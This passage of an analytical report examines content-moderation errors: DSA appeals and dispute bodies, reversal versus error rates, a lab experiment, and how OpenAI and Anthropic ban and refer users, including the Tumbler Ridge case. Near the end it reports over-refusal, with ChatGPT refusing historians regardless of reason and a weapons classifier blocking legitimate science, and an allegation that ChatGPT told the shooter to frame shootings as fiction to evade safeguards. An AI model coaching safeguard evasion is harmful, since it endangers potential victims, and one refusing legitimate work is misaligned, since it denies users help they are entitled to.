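Article 40 could in principle supply the missing posts. It lets approved researchers request non-public data through a national regulator, and lets a wider group study public data. A researcher could ask for a random sample of removed posts with the reason for each, and keep the sample confidential. That would avoid much of the conflict behind the Swedish and Spanish fines, because nobody would publish the material or alert the people who posted it. But requests for non-public data must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, so researchers have no general right to audit a platform's decisions.

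*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the European Commission's review of the act's first two years credits it with giving researchers more access to platform data. Eight months later, *Towards More Granular Reasoning* said that access had not proved reliable. Access could have improved and still be unreliable, since researchers had very little to start with.

The Commission has begun to enforce these duties. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. In December it penalised X for breaching the act's transparency duties (Mondaq's *Sector Update Derecho Digital y TMT* (2025)). It fined the company €120 million for using misleading blue check marks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to public data.

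None of those three grounds concerned the accuracy of X's statements of reasons, even though X's entries were the least consistent among the eight platforms in the first large study. The Commission may have started with the breaches that were easiest to prove. It can prove that a platform blocked researchers by reading the platform's terms and the researchers' correspondence. To prove that the stated reasons were wrong, it would have to obtain the posts and decide the cases again.

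## Do appeals and outside reviewers correct the errors?

Outsiders can't check most decisions because they never see the material. The person who posted it often knows things the company doesn't, such as who took a photograph or who owns a recording, and an appeal lets a reviewer use that knowledge. But an appeal corrects a mistake only if the wronged person complains and the company acts on the result, and in many cases one of these doesn't happen.

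### Who appeals

In *Privacy and Legal Automation*, Penney (2019) asked 1,296 people to imagine that a complaint like those made under American copyright law had led a website to take down something they or a friend had posted. Only 34% said they would challenge a removal they thought was mistaken, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing to do so.

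The French government survey described earlier is more hopeful. Of the people who had had an upload blocked, 58% had challenged the latest block, more than half of them successfully. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because the French respondents were describing real blocks, and many had probably just used a complaint button, while Penney's respondents were imagining something closer to a formal counter-notice, with its oath and the risk of a lawsuit. The French figure also rests on only about 4% of the people surveyed, and people may remember a block better if they fought it.

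Formal counter-notices are rare. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) cites rates often below 1% of the material removed, and WILMap notes that many of the companies surveyed by Urban and colleagues had received none. Automattic (2017), the company behind the blogging service WordPress.com, thinks users stay quiet because they fear an expensive lawsuit, even one they would win. Accurate complaints could also explain the low rates, but Automattic doesn't believe they do, because more than a third of the notices it receives lack required information or get it wrong.

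Another reason is ignorance of the law. About 75% of the fan creators in one survey were unfamiliar with the American takedown law, according to *Fiesler and Zacher (2021) 2*, an entry in Copyright Evidence's database of copyright research. Penney found that telling people about their rights can reduce the chilling effect of takedown notices, and doing so would cost platforms little.

A wrongly treated user who gives up may also post less afterwards. In Penney's survey, 72% said they would be less likely to share even things they had made themselves. Actual behaviour seems to change less. A study of nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts, summarised by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, found that they posted 3.2% fewer tweets after a copyright takedown request. The researchers didn't examine what the users had stopped posting, some of which may have been infringing.

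### Asking the company to look again

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to run an internal complaints process, which users can use without swearing an oath or going to court. By February 2026 users had contested 165 million decisions and platforms had reversed almost 50 million (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' standardised reports for the second half of 2025. These platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed their original decisions in 17.7 million of them (39.1%).

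The apparent rise from 30% to 39% may not be real. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints, but Google didn't disclose the outcomes, so Maynard left them out. If we include them and assume that none led to a reversal, the rate falls to 28%. The Commission didn't explain in its announcement how it treated complaints with no published outcome.

Reversal rates also vary widely between companies. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that people contested and Google Shopping 90.3%, compared with 46.2% at TikTok, 11.8% at Snapchat and 9.6% at YouTube. A shop might remove a listing because a document is missing and restore it when the seller sends the document, in which case the first decision wasn't a mistake. YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions are good, that its reviewers are reluctant to overturn them, or that it gets many complaints with no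 merit.

YouTube imposed 1,516,915 suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in those six months, more than one for every five complaints it decided. All the largest platforms together imposed only 438 suspensions for manifestly unfounded removal notices. Some people who file complaints in bulk surely deserve a suspension, but the earlier evidence on false copyright notices makes it hard to believe that junk complaints outnumber junk notices by thousands to one. The imbalance also gives people who want a post removed less reason to fear suspension than people who want a decision changed.

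Some companies have also made complaining harder than it needs to be. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made binding Meta's commitments to simplify how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content and challenge decisions. Meta has four months to comply. Reaching its reporting tool will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

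Despite these faults, internal complaints correct far more mistakes than any other remedy. Their main weakness is that the company is checking its own work. A second reviewer may notice that the first misread a post, but if the company has trained both to misread a rule, the second will probably repeat the mistake.

### Taking the dispute outside

Very few people take their complaints to an outside body. The largest platforms reported 14,989 disputes taken to outside settlement bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints the platforms decided. The outside bodies ruled on 7,770 disputes, and the platforms lost 85.5% of them, but most of those losses may have had little to do with whether the platform was right.

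The records of Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute settlement body in Dublin, help explain why. It handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. A user fills in a free online form, and the centre checks that it covers that kind of dispute. It then asks the platform for the material, and the centre's staff decide whether the platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions that refer to human rights. If the platform hasn't sent the material within 30 days, the centre may make a default decision, which means it rules for the user without reviewing the case. A decision takes 65 days on average.

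Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. The table uses figures from its *Transparency Report*. The number of default decisions for suspended accounts is the total minus the other two kinds of decision.

| What the user disputed | Decisions after seeing the material | Against the platform | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
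| Removal of a post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Refusal to remove a post | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

The platforms lost 59% of the cases in which the centre saw the material. Counting default decisions as losses would raise this to 88%, close to the 85.5% in the platforms' own reports, which don't separate defaults from reviewed cases. There is a similar gap at User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights ruled the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025, but in 72.1% of those given a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo both work for User Rights.

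### From reversal rate to error rate

Even the 59% says little about how often platforms are wrong, because people choose which decisions to dispute. Let e be the share of all a platform's decisions that are wrong, w the share of wronged users who appeal, and c the share of correctly treated users who appeal. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, successful appeals are e × w of all decisions and failed appeals are (1 − e) × c. If r is the reversal rate, then

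r / (1 − r) = e / (1 − e) × w / c.

A reversal rate of 59% makes the left-hand side about 1.44. If wronged users and correctly treated users are equally likely to appeal, w / c is 1 and the error rate is also 59%. If wronged users are ten times as likely to appeal, the error rate is about 13%, and if they are a hundred times as likely, it is 1.4%. The error rate could also be higher than the reversal rate, because spammers and swindlers have income to protect and so a strong reason to appeal. If correctly treated users were twice as likely to appeal as wronged ones, the error rate would be 74%. Nobody has measured w / c for any large platform, so a 59% reversal rate is compatible with a very good system or a terrible one.

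The centre's cases are an unusual selection in other ways too. Almost half of those it reviewed, 1,433 out of 2,907, concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. The centre ruled against the platform in 70% of these, compared with 48% of its other cases. More than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes came from three campaign groups in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium. These groups look for posts that they think break the rules, and some campaigners say they want to build up evidence of wider failures. That's a good use of the system, but these cases show only how often platforms fail on posts that campaigners pick.

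The mix of cases could affect the newest figures. The centre's reversal rate rose to 74% for October 2025 to September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The centre began accepting disputes about fraud and scams in December 2025, and these became its largest group of eligible disputes between April and September 2026. It found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases where a platform had left up a suspected scam, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Adding many such cases would raise the average even if platforms' decisions were as good as before, though platforms may also have got worse.

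The results are more useful for identifying the kind of mistake a platform tends to make. In disputes about restricted goods, such as drugs or weapons, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave a post up. Platforms therefore seem too quick to remove posts about these goods. With hate speech, their mistake was more often leaving posts up. They did especially badly in disputes from the Slovak group, losing 84% of them. Most of those posts were in Slovak, a language in which platforms may have few moderators. These samples are small and not random, but they suggest which kinds of decisions a regulator should sample at random.

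### Winning by default

The centre can usually review a post that is still online by following the user's link, whether or not the platform cooperates. When the platform has removed the post or suspended the account, only the platform has the material. Of the disputes it decided, the centre reviewed about two thirds of those over posts left up, about one third of those over removed posts and fewer than 3% of those over suspended accounts. Outside review is therefore weakest against over-removal.

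For suspended accounts, the centre asks the platform for the last post that allegedly broke the rules. Meta supplied material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the post, although the user has given the details the platforms agreed were enough, or they send something of little use, such as the user's profile description. They also argue that the law on outside review of disputes doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations, which the centre says is wrong.

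Some of this may be due to real technical difficulty. Eder and colleagues say that some platforms struggle to trace a decision through their own systems. They also report that a complex sign-up process for dispute bodies hindered cooperation in about 44% of the admissible cases at one Austrian body. But a company that cannot find the post for which it banned someone would also struggle to review the ban properly itself.

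YouTube was the slowest to cooperate. By August 2025 it had sent the centre nothing, and the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). The first material arrived after the two had finalised a data-sharing agreement. Privacy is a fair reason to want such an agreement, since a deleted video may show people who never agreed to let a reviewer in Dublin watch it. Privacy is a weaker explanation for why YouTube's owner, Google, supplied only two of the more than 850 items the centre requested between October 2025 and September 2026. YouTube also maintains that comments fall outside the act.

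Because platforms decide which cases to hand over, they can also influence the reversal rate. The centre overturned 35% of the account suspensions it reviewed, its lowest rate for any kind of dispute. Platforms may be more careful about suspensions, or they may find it easier to hand over the offending post when there was one, but we can't tell which because over 97% of the cases are missing.

A default decision prevents a platform from winning by staying silent. But nobody has reasoned through the ruling, and the platform can ignore it. Someone who has lost ten years of photographs and an income along with an account gains very little from winning this way. The centre says it hears every week from frustrated users who expected more.

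### Do platforms obey?

These rulings aren't binding, and whether they are followed depends heavily on the company. User Rights checked how often platforms ended up handling the material as it recommended, including cases where it had agreed with the platform. TikTok did so in close to 90% of cases and Meta's platforms in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta.

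Differences between the cases could explain some of that gap, but surely not most of it. Appeals Centre Europe reports much the same problem. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the disputes from the three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In March 2026 it received hundreds of disputes about racist comments posted on Instagram after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the comments compared black players to monkeys. By the time of its report, it had reviewed 20 of these cases and ruled against Meta in all of them, but several of the comments were still up.

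Meta sometimes follows the centre's recommendations. When a Czech photographer complained about the removal of an artistic nude with both nipples blurred, the centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so about three months after the complaint.

Many successful disputes also end before anyone rules on them. User Rights first passes the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision immediately. This step settled 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, including more than half at one platform but about 2% at another. Prompting these early reversals may be the most useful thing the outside bodies do. The prospect of a review makes the company reconsider, and the user gets a result quickly even though the body can't enforce a ruling.

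### Binding decisions for a very few

Meta's Oversight Board does have that power. Meta set it up as an independent body to decide selected disputes about posts on its platforms, and must obey the board's rulings on whether a post stays up. The board has issued more than 200 of these binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations about Meta's wider policies, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos, who both sit on the board, concede that it is "far from perfect".

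The board decides too few cases to correct more than a negligible share of individual mistakes. Facebook and Instagram appear to account for about 15 million of the internal complaints in Maynard's figures for the second half of 2025. Even if the board had made 200 decisions in those six months, all about European users, it would have dealt with about one complaint in 75,000.

The board's defenders can reply that nobody judges a supreme court by the number of cases it hears. The board picks disputes that raise general questions, publishes its reasons, and can change the rule for everyone through a recommendation. This is a good argument, but the 75% figure is weak evidence for it, because the figure counts partial adoption as success and gives trivial changes the same weight as important ones. A single good recommendation about an automated filter could prevent more wrong removals than all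 the board's rulings together, or Meta could adopt 225 recommendations that make very little difference.

### Making a wrong removal cost something

Appeals could also prevent mistakes if losing one cost the company enough to make it more careful the first time. Fiala and Husovec's *Using Experimental Evidence to Design Optimal Notice and Takedown Process* reports a 2018 laboratory test of this idea with 80 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In each pair, one student played a platform and the other a creator, with mazes in place of legal disputes.

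1. The platform player had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a way through. Answering yes meant taking the creator's content down, and no meant keeping it up. In the rounds they analysed, half the mazes had a way through.
2. Both players started with 10 tokens. A takedown cost the creator 4, whether or not it was correct, and cost the platform nothing. Each time the platform wrongly kept something up, its chance of losing all its earnings from that set of five rounds rose by 10 percentage points.
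3. The creator, who had 30 seconds to study the maze, could pay 2 tokens to complain. The complaint had a 25% chance of getting through. If it did, the platform lost 1 token and could change its answer.

These rules reproduce the incentives described at the start of this report. A set of five rounds was worth up to about 50 tokens to the platform, so it lost about 5 tokens on average when it wrongly kept something up and almost nothing when it wrongly removed something. Its removal threshold was therefore close to zero, and creators had little reason to complain.

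Half of the students then played with an outside reviewer added. A creator whose first complaint had failed could pay a 5-token fee to take the case to a computer that always ruled correctly. The creator lost the fee if the removal was correct. If it was wrong, the platform had to restore the content and pay the creator 8 tokens, the fee plus 3 more. If every wronged creator had used the reviewer, a wrong removal would have cost the platform 8 tokens, and its removal threshold would have risen to 8 / (8 + 5), or about 62%.

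Each version of the game produced 200 decisions for analysis, and the platform players' answers were as follows.

| Platform's answer | No reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 109 | 130 |
| Wrong removal | 70 | 38 |
| Wrongly kept up | 21 | 32 |

With the reviewer, wrong removals fell from 35% of all decisions to 19%, and then to 10% after creators complained. Platforms removed 149 items without the reviewer and 106 with it, when the correct number was 100. They also left up more items that they should have removed, as expected when the threshold for removal rises, but the sample was too small to show whether that increase was more than chance. Creators also earned more with the reviewer, while platforms earned less.

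The 2018 paper attributes the first part of the improvement to the mere threat of review. In the 2022 published version, Fiala and Husovec give more weight to the complaints themselves and find that platforms became more accurate only on the easier mazes. This makes sense because a penalty can persuade a company to read a complaint before acting on it, but doesn't make hard cases easier to judge.

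The experiment also allows a rare comparison between a reversal rate and the error rate behind it, because the researchers knew every answer. With the reviewer available, 36% of the removals were wrong, and 48% of the complaints to the reviewer succeeded. Wronged creators were therefore only somewhat more likely to complain than the others. This is partly because a creator at that stage stood to gain 7 tokens or lose 5, so complaining had a positive expected return for anyone who thought there was more than about a 42% chance that the removal was wrong. On the easier mazes, where creators had a better idea of the answer, 67% of the complaints succeeded.

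Real disputes would be messier than those in the laboratory, because no human reviewer is always right and real platforms receive good and bad complaints in very unequal numbers. But the most important differences from the European system are in the rules on payment and compliance. In the laboratory, the platform had to carry out the ruling and paid only when it was wrong. It also could not withhold the maze.

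Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, report that the EU's eleven dispute bodies are all currently free to users and that platforms pay whether they win or lose. (Eder and colleagues mention a nominal filing fee at the Hungarian one.) Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards the number of disputes over their quality. It also weakens the incentive that Fiala and Husovec tested, because once a user has gone to an outside body, the platform pays the same whether its original decision was right or wrong. At least one new body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), seems closer to their experiment. It opened in Ireland in September for disputes about illegal content, and says that platforms will pay for the decisions that go against them.

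Charging users too would discourage hopeless complaints, but probably also some good ones. In the laboratory, creators took 31 of 33 eligible cases to the reviewer, even though the fee was larger than the 4 tokens they had lost. But they were students playing with tokens, and the reviewer was never wrong. Many respondents in Penney's survey wouldn't challenge a mistake even when no fee was mentioned.

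## How do AI developers police their users?

When a record label objects to a video on YouTube, it identifies itself and makes a claim, and YouTube has to respond. When someone asks a chatbot how to hurt a classmate, there may be no one to complain, because no one else knows about the conversation. The company running the chatbot has to notice the problem itself, then decide whether to refuse the request, warn the user, close the account or call the police. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each described how they do this.

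### From a flagged message to a police report

A developer's usage policy lists what its customers may and may not do with its models. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November and warns that people who break the rules may lose access. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post from April, explains how the company enforces its rules on violence.

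1. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions that could meaningfully help someone commit violence. The model may still discuss violence for historical or educational reasons, but should leave out operational detail.
2. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers, which sort content into categories, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.
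3. Trained staff read what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or find a violation.
4. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account and looks for others belonging to the same person. The user can appeal to OpenAI.
5. A few cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation. If it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

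Most cases should end well before a ban. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans people only for egregious behaviour, according to its undated help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers, each of which checks for one kind of harm while the main conversation continues.

It is unclear how often a person looks at a case. OpenAI's April post says trained staff assess whatever the software flags, but the company's transparency page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), says only that they "may" do so. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Its *Abuse monitoring* says that automated review comes first and that staff may be brought in when the software's confidence is too low.

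The developers wrote nearly all of these rules themselves.

| Step | Who wrote the rule | Did a law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy, refusals and warnings | The developer | Mostly not |
| Scanning conversations | The developer | Not in the US, even for child abuse images |
| Reasons and appeals for bans | The developer, and the EU for services its law covers | Only for those services |
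| Reporting child sexual abuse material | US Congress | Yes, once the company knows of it |
| Reporting planned violence | The developer | Not in Canada when OpenAI faced the decision described below |

AI developers largely decide what counts as a violation and what to do about it, including for threats to kill. The main exception is child abuse material. US law requires online services to report any they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that runs a central tip line. Anthropic sent it 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Hash matching, which detects copies of known images, produced 12,614 of these, and a classifier for images not yet catalogued produced 2,018.

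### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. The table combines the January and July editions of its transparency page, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from its rounded totals.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
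| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold, but the number of people doing something dangerous may not have risen as much. Claude may have gained users, or Anthropic may have become better at spotting accounts that one person opens in bulk. An Anthropic help page lists the grounds for a ban as repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported country. The total therefore includes people who signed up from the wrong country as well as people who tried to build a weapon.

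The rise of about 25-fold in successful appeals is more worrying. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic began banning people on weaker evidence, but its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or the two periods may not be comparable. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 42,000 reversals all came from the 398,000 appeals or partly from older ones. It warns of slow replies on its help page, so many appeals may still have been waiting at the end of June. In that case, the success rate among decided appeals was higher than 10.6%.

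As with platforms, the reversal rate differs from the error rate. If every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic's reviewers never made a mistake, about 42,000 bans were wrong, or 0.37%. If wrongly banned users were ten times as likely to appeal as other banned users, the earlier formula gives an error rate of about 1.2%, or some 130,000 accounts. If all banned users were equally likely to appeal, it gives 10.6%, or 1.2 million. The true figure could be near the bottom of this range, particularly if most of the bans hit spam accounts whose owners never appeal.

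Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by giving the reason for each ban. Even dividing the total among unsupported countries, bulk accounts and attempts at violence would show which kind of decision its reviewers reverse most. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how many bans software imposes without human review, or who decides appeals beyond naming its Safeguards team. That team also designs the detection systems, so it may be checking its own work.

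### What else developers disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act should in principle make companies disclose more detail, because it requires reports on content moderation in a standard format. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, but only the parts of the Claude.ai service that fall within the act. The overview doesn't list those parts, though it mentions that Anthropic has its search provider block certain web addresses, which suggests that web search is one of them. Anthropic adds that the EU's templates are "not always suitable" for its service. This complaint is fair, since lawmakers designed the act mainly for companies that host and spread other people's posts, and most conversations with Claude stay between the user and the model.

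OpenAI also files reports under the act, and its report for 2024 includes accounts it closed for content violations. Its general transparency page has no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI says it "may" tell banned users why they were banned, and it warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to action.

OpenAI publishes detailed accounts of selected cases. In August, its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group of banned accounts that had promoted a fake think tank with copied academic work and an index praising Russia. Such reports show a good deal about how people misuse chatbots, but they don't show how often OpenAI bans the wrong person, because a company has little reason to write up its mistakes.

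### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented decision about a single user became public only after she had killed eight people. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Her conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account but did not report her to anyone.

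On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an education assistant and herself. Another 27 people were injured.

OpenAI explained itself two weeks later in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its head of global policy, O'Leary (2026). She wrote that reviewers had considered both whether the account broke the rules and whether to tell the police, but had not found "credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". She added that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

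The ban therefore did little more than interrupt her. It may also have ended OpenAI's best chance to watch her, since OpenAI had flagged one account but missed her next one.

The letter also described looser criteria for referrals, which now account for users who may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack even when one is likely. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds in the automated systems.

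Some of this work had apparently begun before the shooting. O'Leary, writing 16 days after the attack, dated the consultation with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago". She didn't mention reviewing earlier bans under the new criteria. Such a review might have found the June account in time, depending on when the new criteria took effect.

The plaintiffs in the later lawsuits allege that two reviewers at OpenAI thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the authorities. OpenAI maintains that the case did not meet its threshold. Both accounts could be true, because a manager can apply a strict threshold correctly and still overrule a reviewer who is right about the danger. OpenAI had set the threshold itself, and no legislature or court had considered it.

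### Apology, lawsuits and a bill

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. By then, Canada's AI minister had said that the company's promises did "not go far enough". The promises were voluntary, and OpenAI could withdraw them at any time.

After the families sued, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits at the start of September, which British Columbia's premier blamed on OpenAI walking out of mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit in California that month, arguing that "One telephone call to the RCMP," the national police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). No court has tested that claim, and nobody can know what the police would have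 done with a report in June 2025, eight months before the attack.

By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss them all. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) describes the main legal dispute. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn anyone, and that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games.

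One weakness in the comparison with therapists is that a therapist knows the patient, while OpenAI's reviewers had only a transcript and perhaps a history of other chats. Still, the reviewers had read the conversations, and if the allegations are right, some of them were alarmed. The company's lack of a therapist's licence doesn't make their warning less credible, but it may still decide the case, because a court has to find a legal duty as well as a mistake.

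OpenAI also fought to keep the chat logs sealed. On 3 December the judge refused a blanket seal and ordered most of the material released on 8 December, but withheld conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge found the reference "vague" and noted that the province opposed the seal, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If the files include the conversations from June 2025, outsiders will be able to compare a referral decision with the evidence behind it, which they can almost never do.

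British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had less success. The office asked OpenAI about its policies and its dealings with Van Rootselaar. When the company didn't comply, the office opened an investigation in June into how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its replies might have influenced Van Rootselaar's behaviour. In September, it ordered OpenAI to answer. OpenAI is now challenging the order in court, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

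The federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and establish crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general wanted it soon but thought it fell short (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The government's legal review lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill might affect (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms restrains governments, so a company that reads its customers' conversations on its own initiative largely escapes scrutiny under it.

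### An arrest in Brazil and 200 referrals

An OpenAI referral in 2026 led to an arrest in Brazil. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, recounts the case from a Kyrgyz news site's summary of a BBC report. A 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy.

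The referral may have saved a child's life, but it may also have deprived an innocent man of his freedom for nearly two months. He denies guilt, and no verdict has been reported. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If true, this is a serious omission, because a remark can look very different depending on whether the user or the chatbot raised the subject.

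OpenAI cited the case on 30 October, when it announced that it had made over 200 referrals between July and September, which it said were helping to disrupt violent plots. According to O'Leary's letter, ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI reported roughly one user in a million, or fewer, over those three months.

That is too little information to tell whether 200 is a lot. OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters, so nobody can see how much the looser criteria affected the number. As Rijo points out, it also didn't reveal which countries or agencies received the referrals, or how many led to an arrest or a charge. OpenAI may be reporting too few people if the police found a real danger in 150 cases, but it is probably reporting too many if they found a real danger in only five.

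OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures.

### Should the company call the police?

Referring users to the police may do harm beyond the occasional false alarm. Users tell chatbots things they might tell nobody else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expect the police to read those thoughts, the ones who most need help may stop asking for it. Earlier evidence on copyright takedowns suggests that people overstate how much such fears would change their behaviour, but a police visit is far more frightening than losing a video. Referrals are also more dangerous in some countries than in others, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed where it sends them.

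False alarms are a serious problem too, because so few users are planning an attack. Suppose a service has 200 million users and 200 of them are planning one. Its software catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. It then flags 180 planners and about 20,000 innocent people. If human reviewers clear 99% of the innocent people and none of the planners, about 380 people remain flagged, and about 200 of them are innocent. These numbers are invented, but even a system much better than most would report many people who had done nothing.

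Many people would accept that trade, since the 180 correct reports might prevent dozens of deaths. The reviewers have also already read the conversations, so users have lost some privacy before anyone calls the police. The obvious alternative, a ban, failed at Tumbler Ridge. A dangerous person who is banned learns that someone has noticed, but nobody else gets the chance to intervene.

The case for referrals is strongest when trained reviewers have read the whole conversation and think an attack is likely, and weaker when the company is mainly protecting itself, which is a growing risk. The removal threshold from the start of this report applies here too, with a missed attacker in place of unlawful material. Before Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had little reason to expect serious consequences for not reporting a user. Now it faces 41 lawsuits, and Florida has opened a criminal investigation after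 ChatGPT allegedly advised a gunman at Florida State University. A wrong referral harms the company much less, because the person may never learn who reported them. OpenAI therefore has a strong incentive to report doubtful cases, and innocent people who are reported have no appeal that could undo a police visit.

### Blocking legitimate requests

The pressure to prevent violence also affects users who only want information. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even when the detail is available elsewhere. It will not reconstruct an attack or describe how the killer got the weapons. OpenAI wrote that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*), so a historian of school shootings gets the same refusal as someone hoping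 to imitate one.

OpenAI has a reason for ignoring the user's explanation, which is that users can invent one. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get round its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press. But an error rate based on OpenAI's own rules won't count the harm to legitimate users, because the rule requires refusing the historian.

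Biologists and security engineers face a similar problem. An engineer testing her employer's server needs much of the same code as a criminal attacking it, and a filter that checks only the request can't verify that she has permission. In its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic reported that a filter against requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. The extra refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly. If legitimate chemistry and biology made up 1% of conversations and accounted for all the extra refusals, the filter would block 38% of those conversations. As with Content ID and old music, the average rate can be low while the rate is very high for people whose work resembles what the filter is meant to block.

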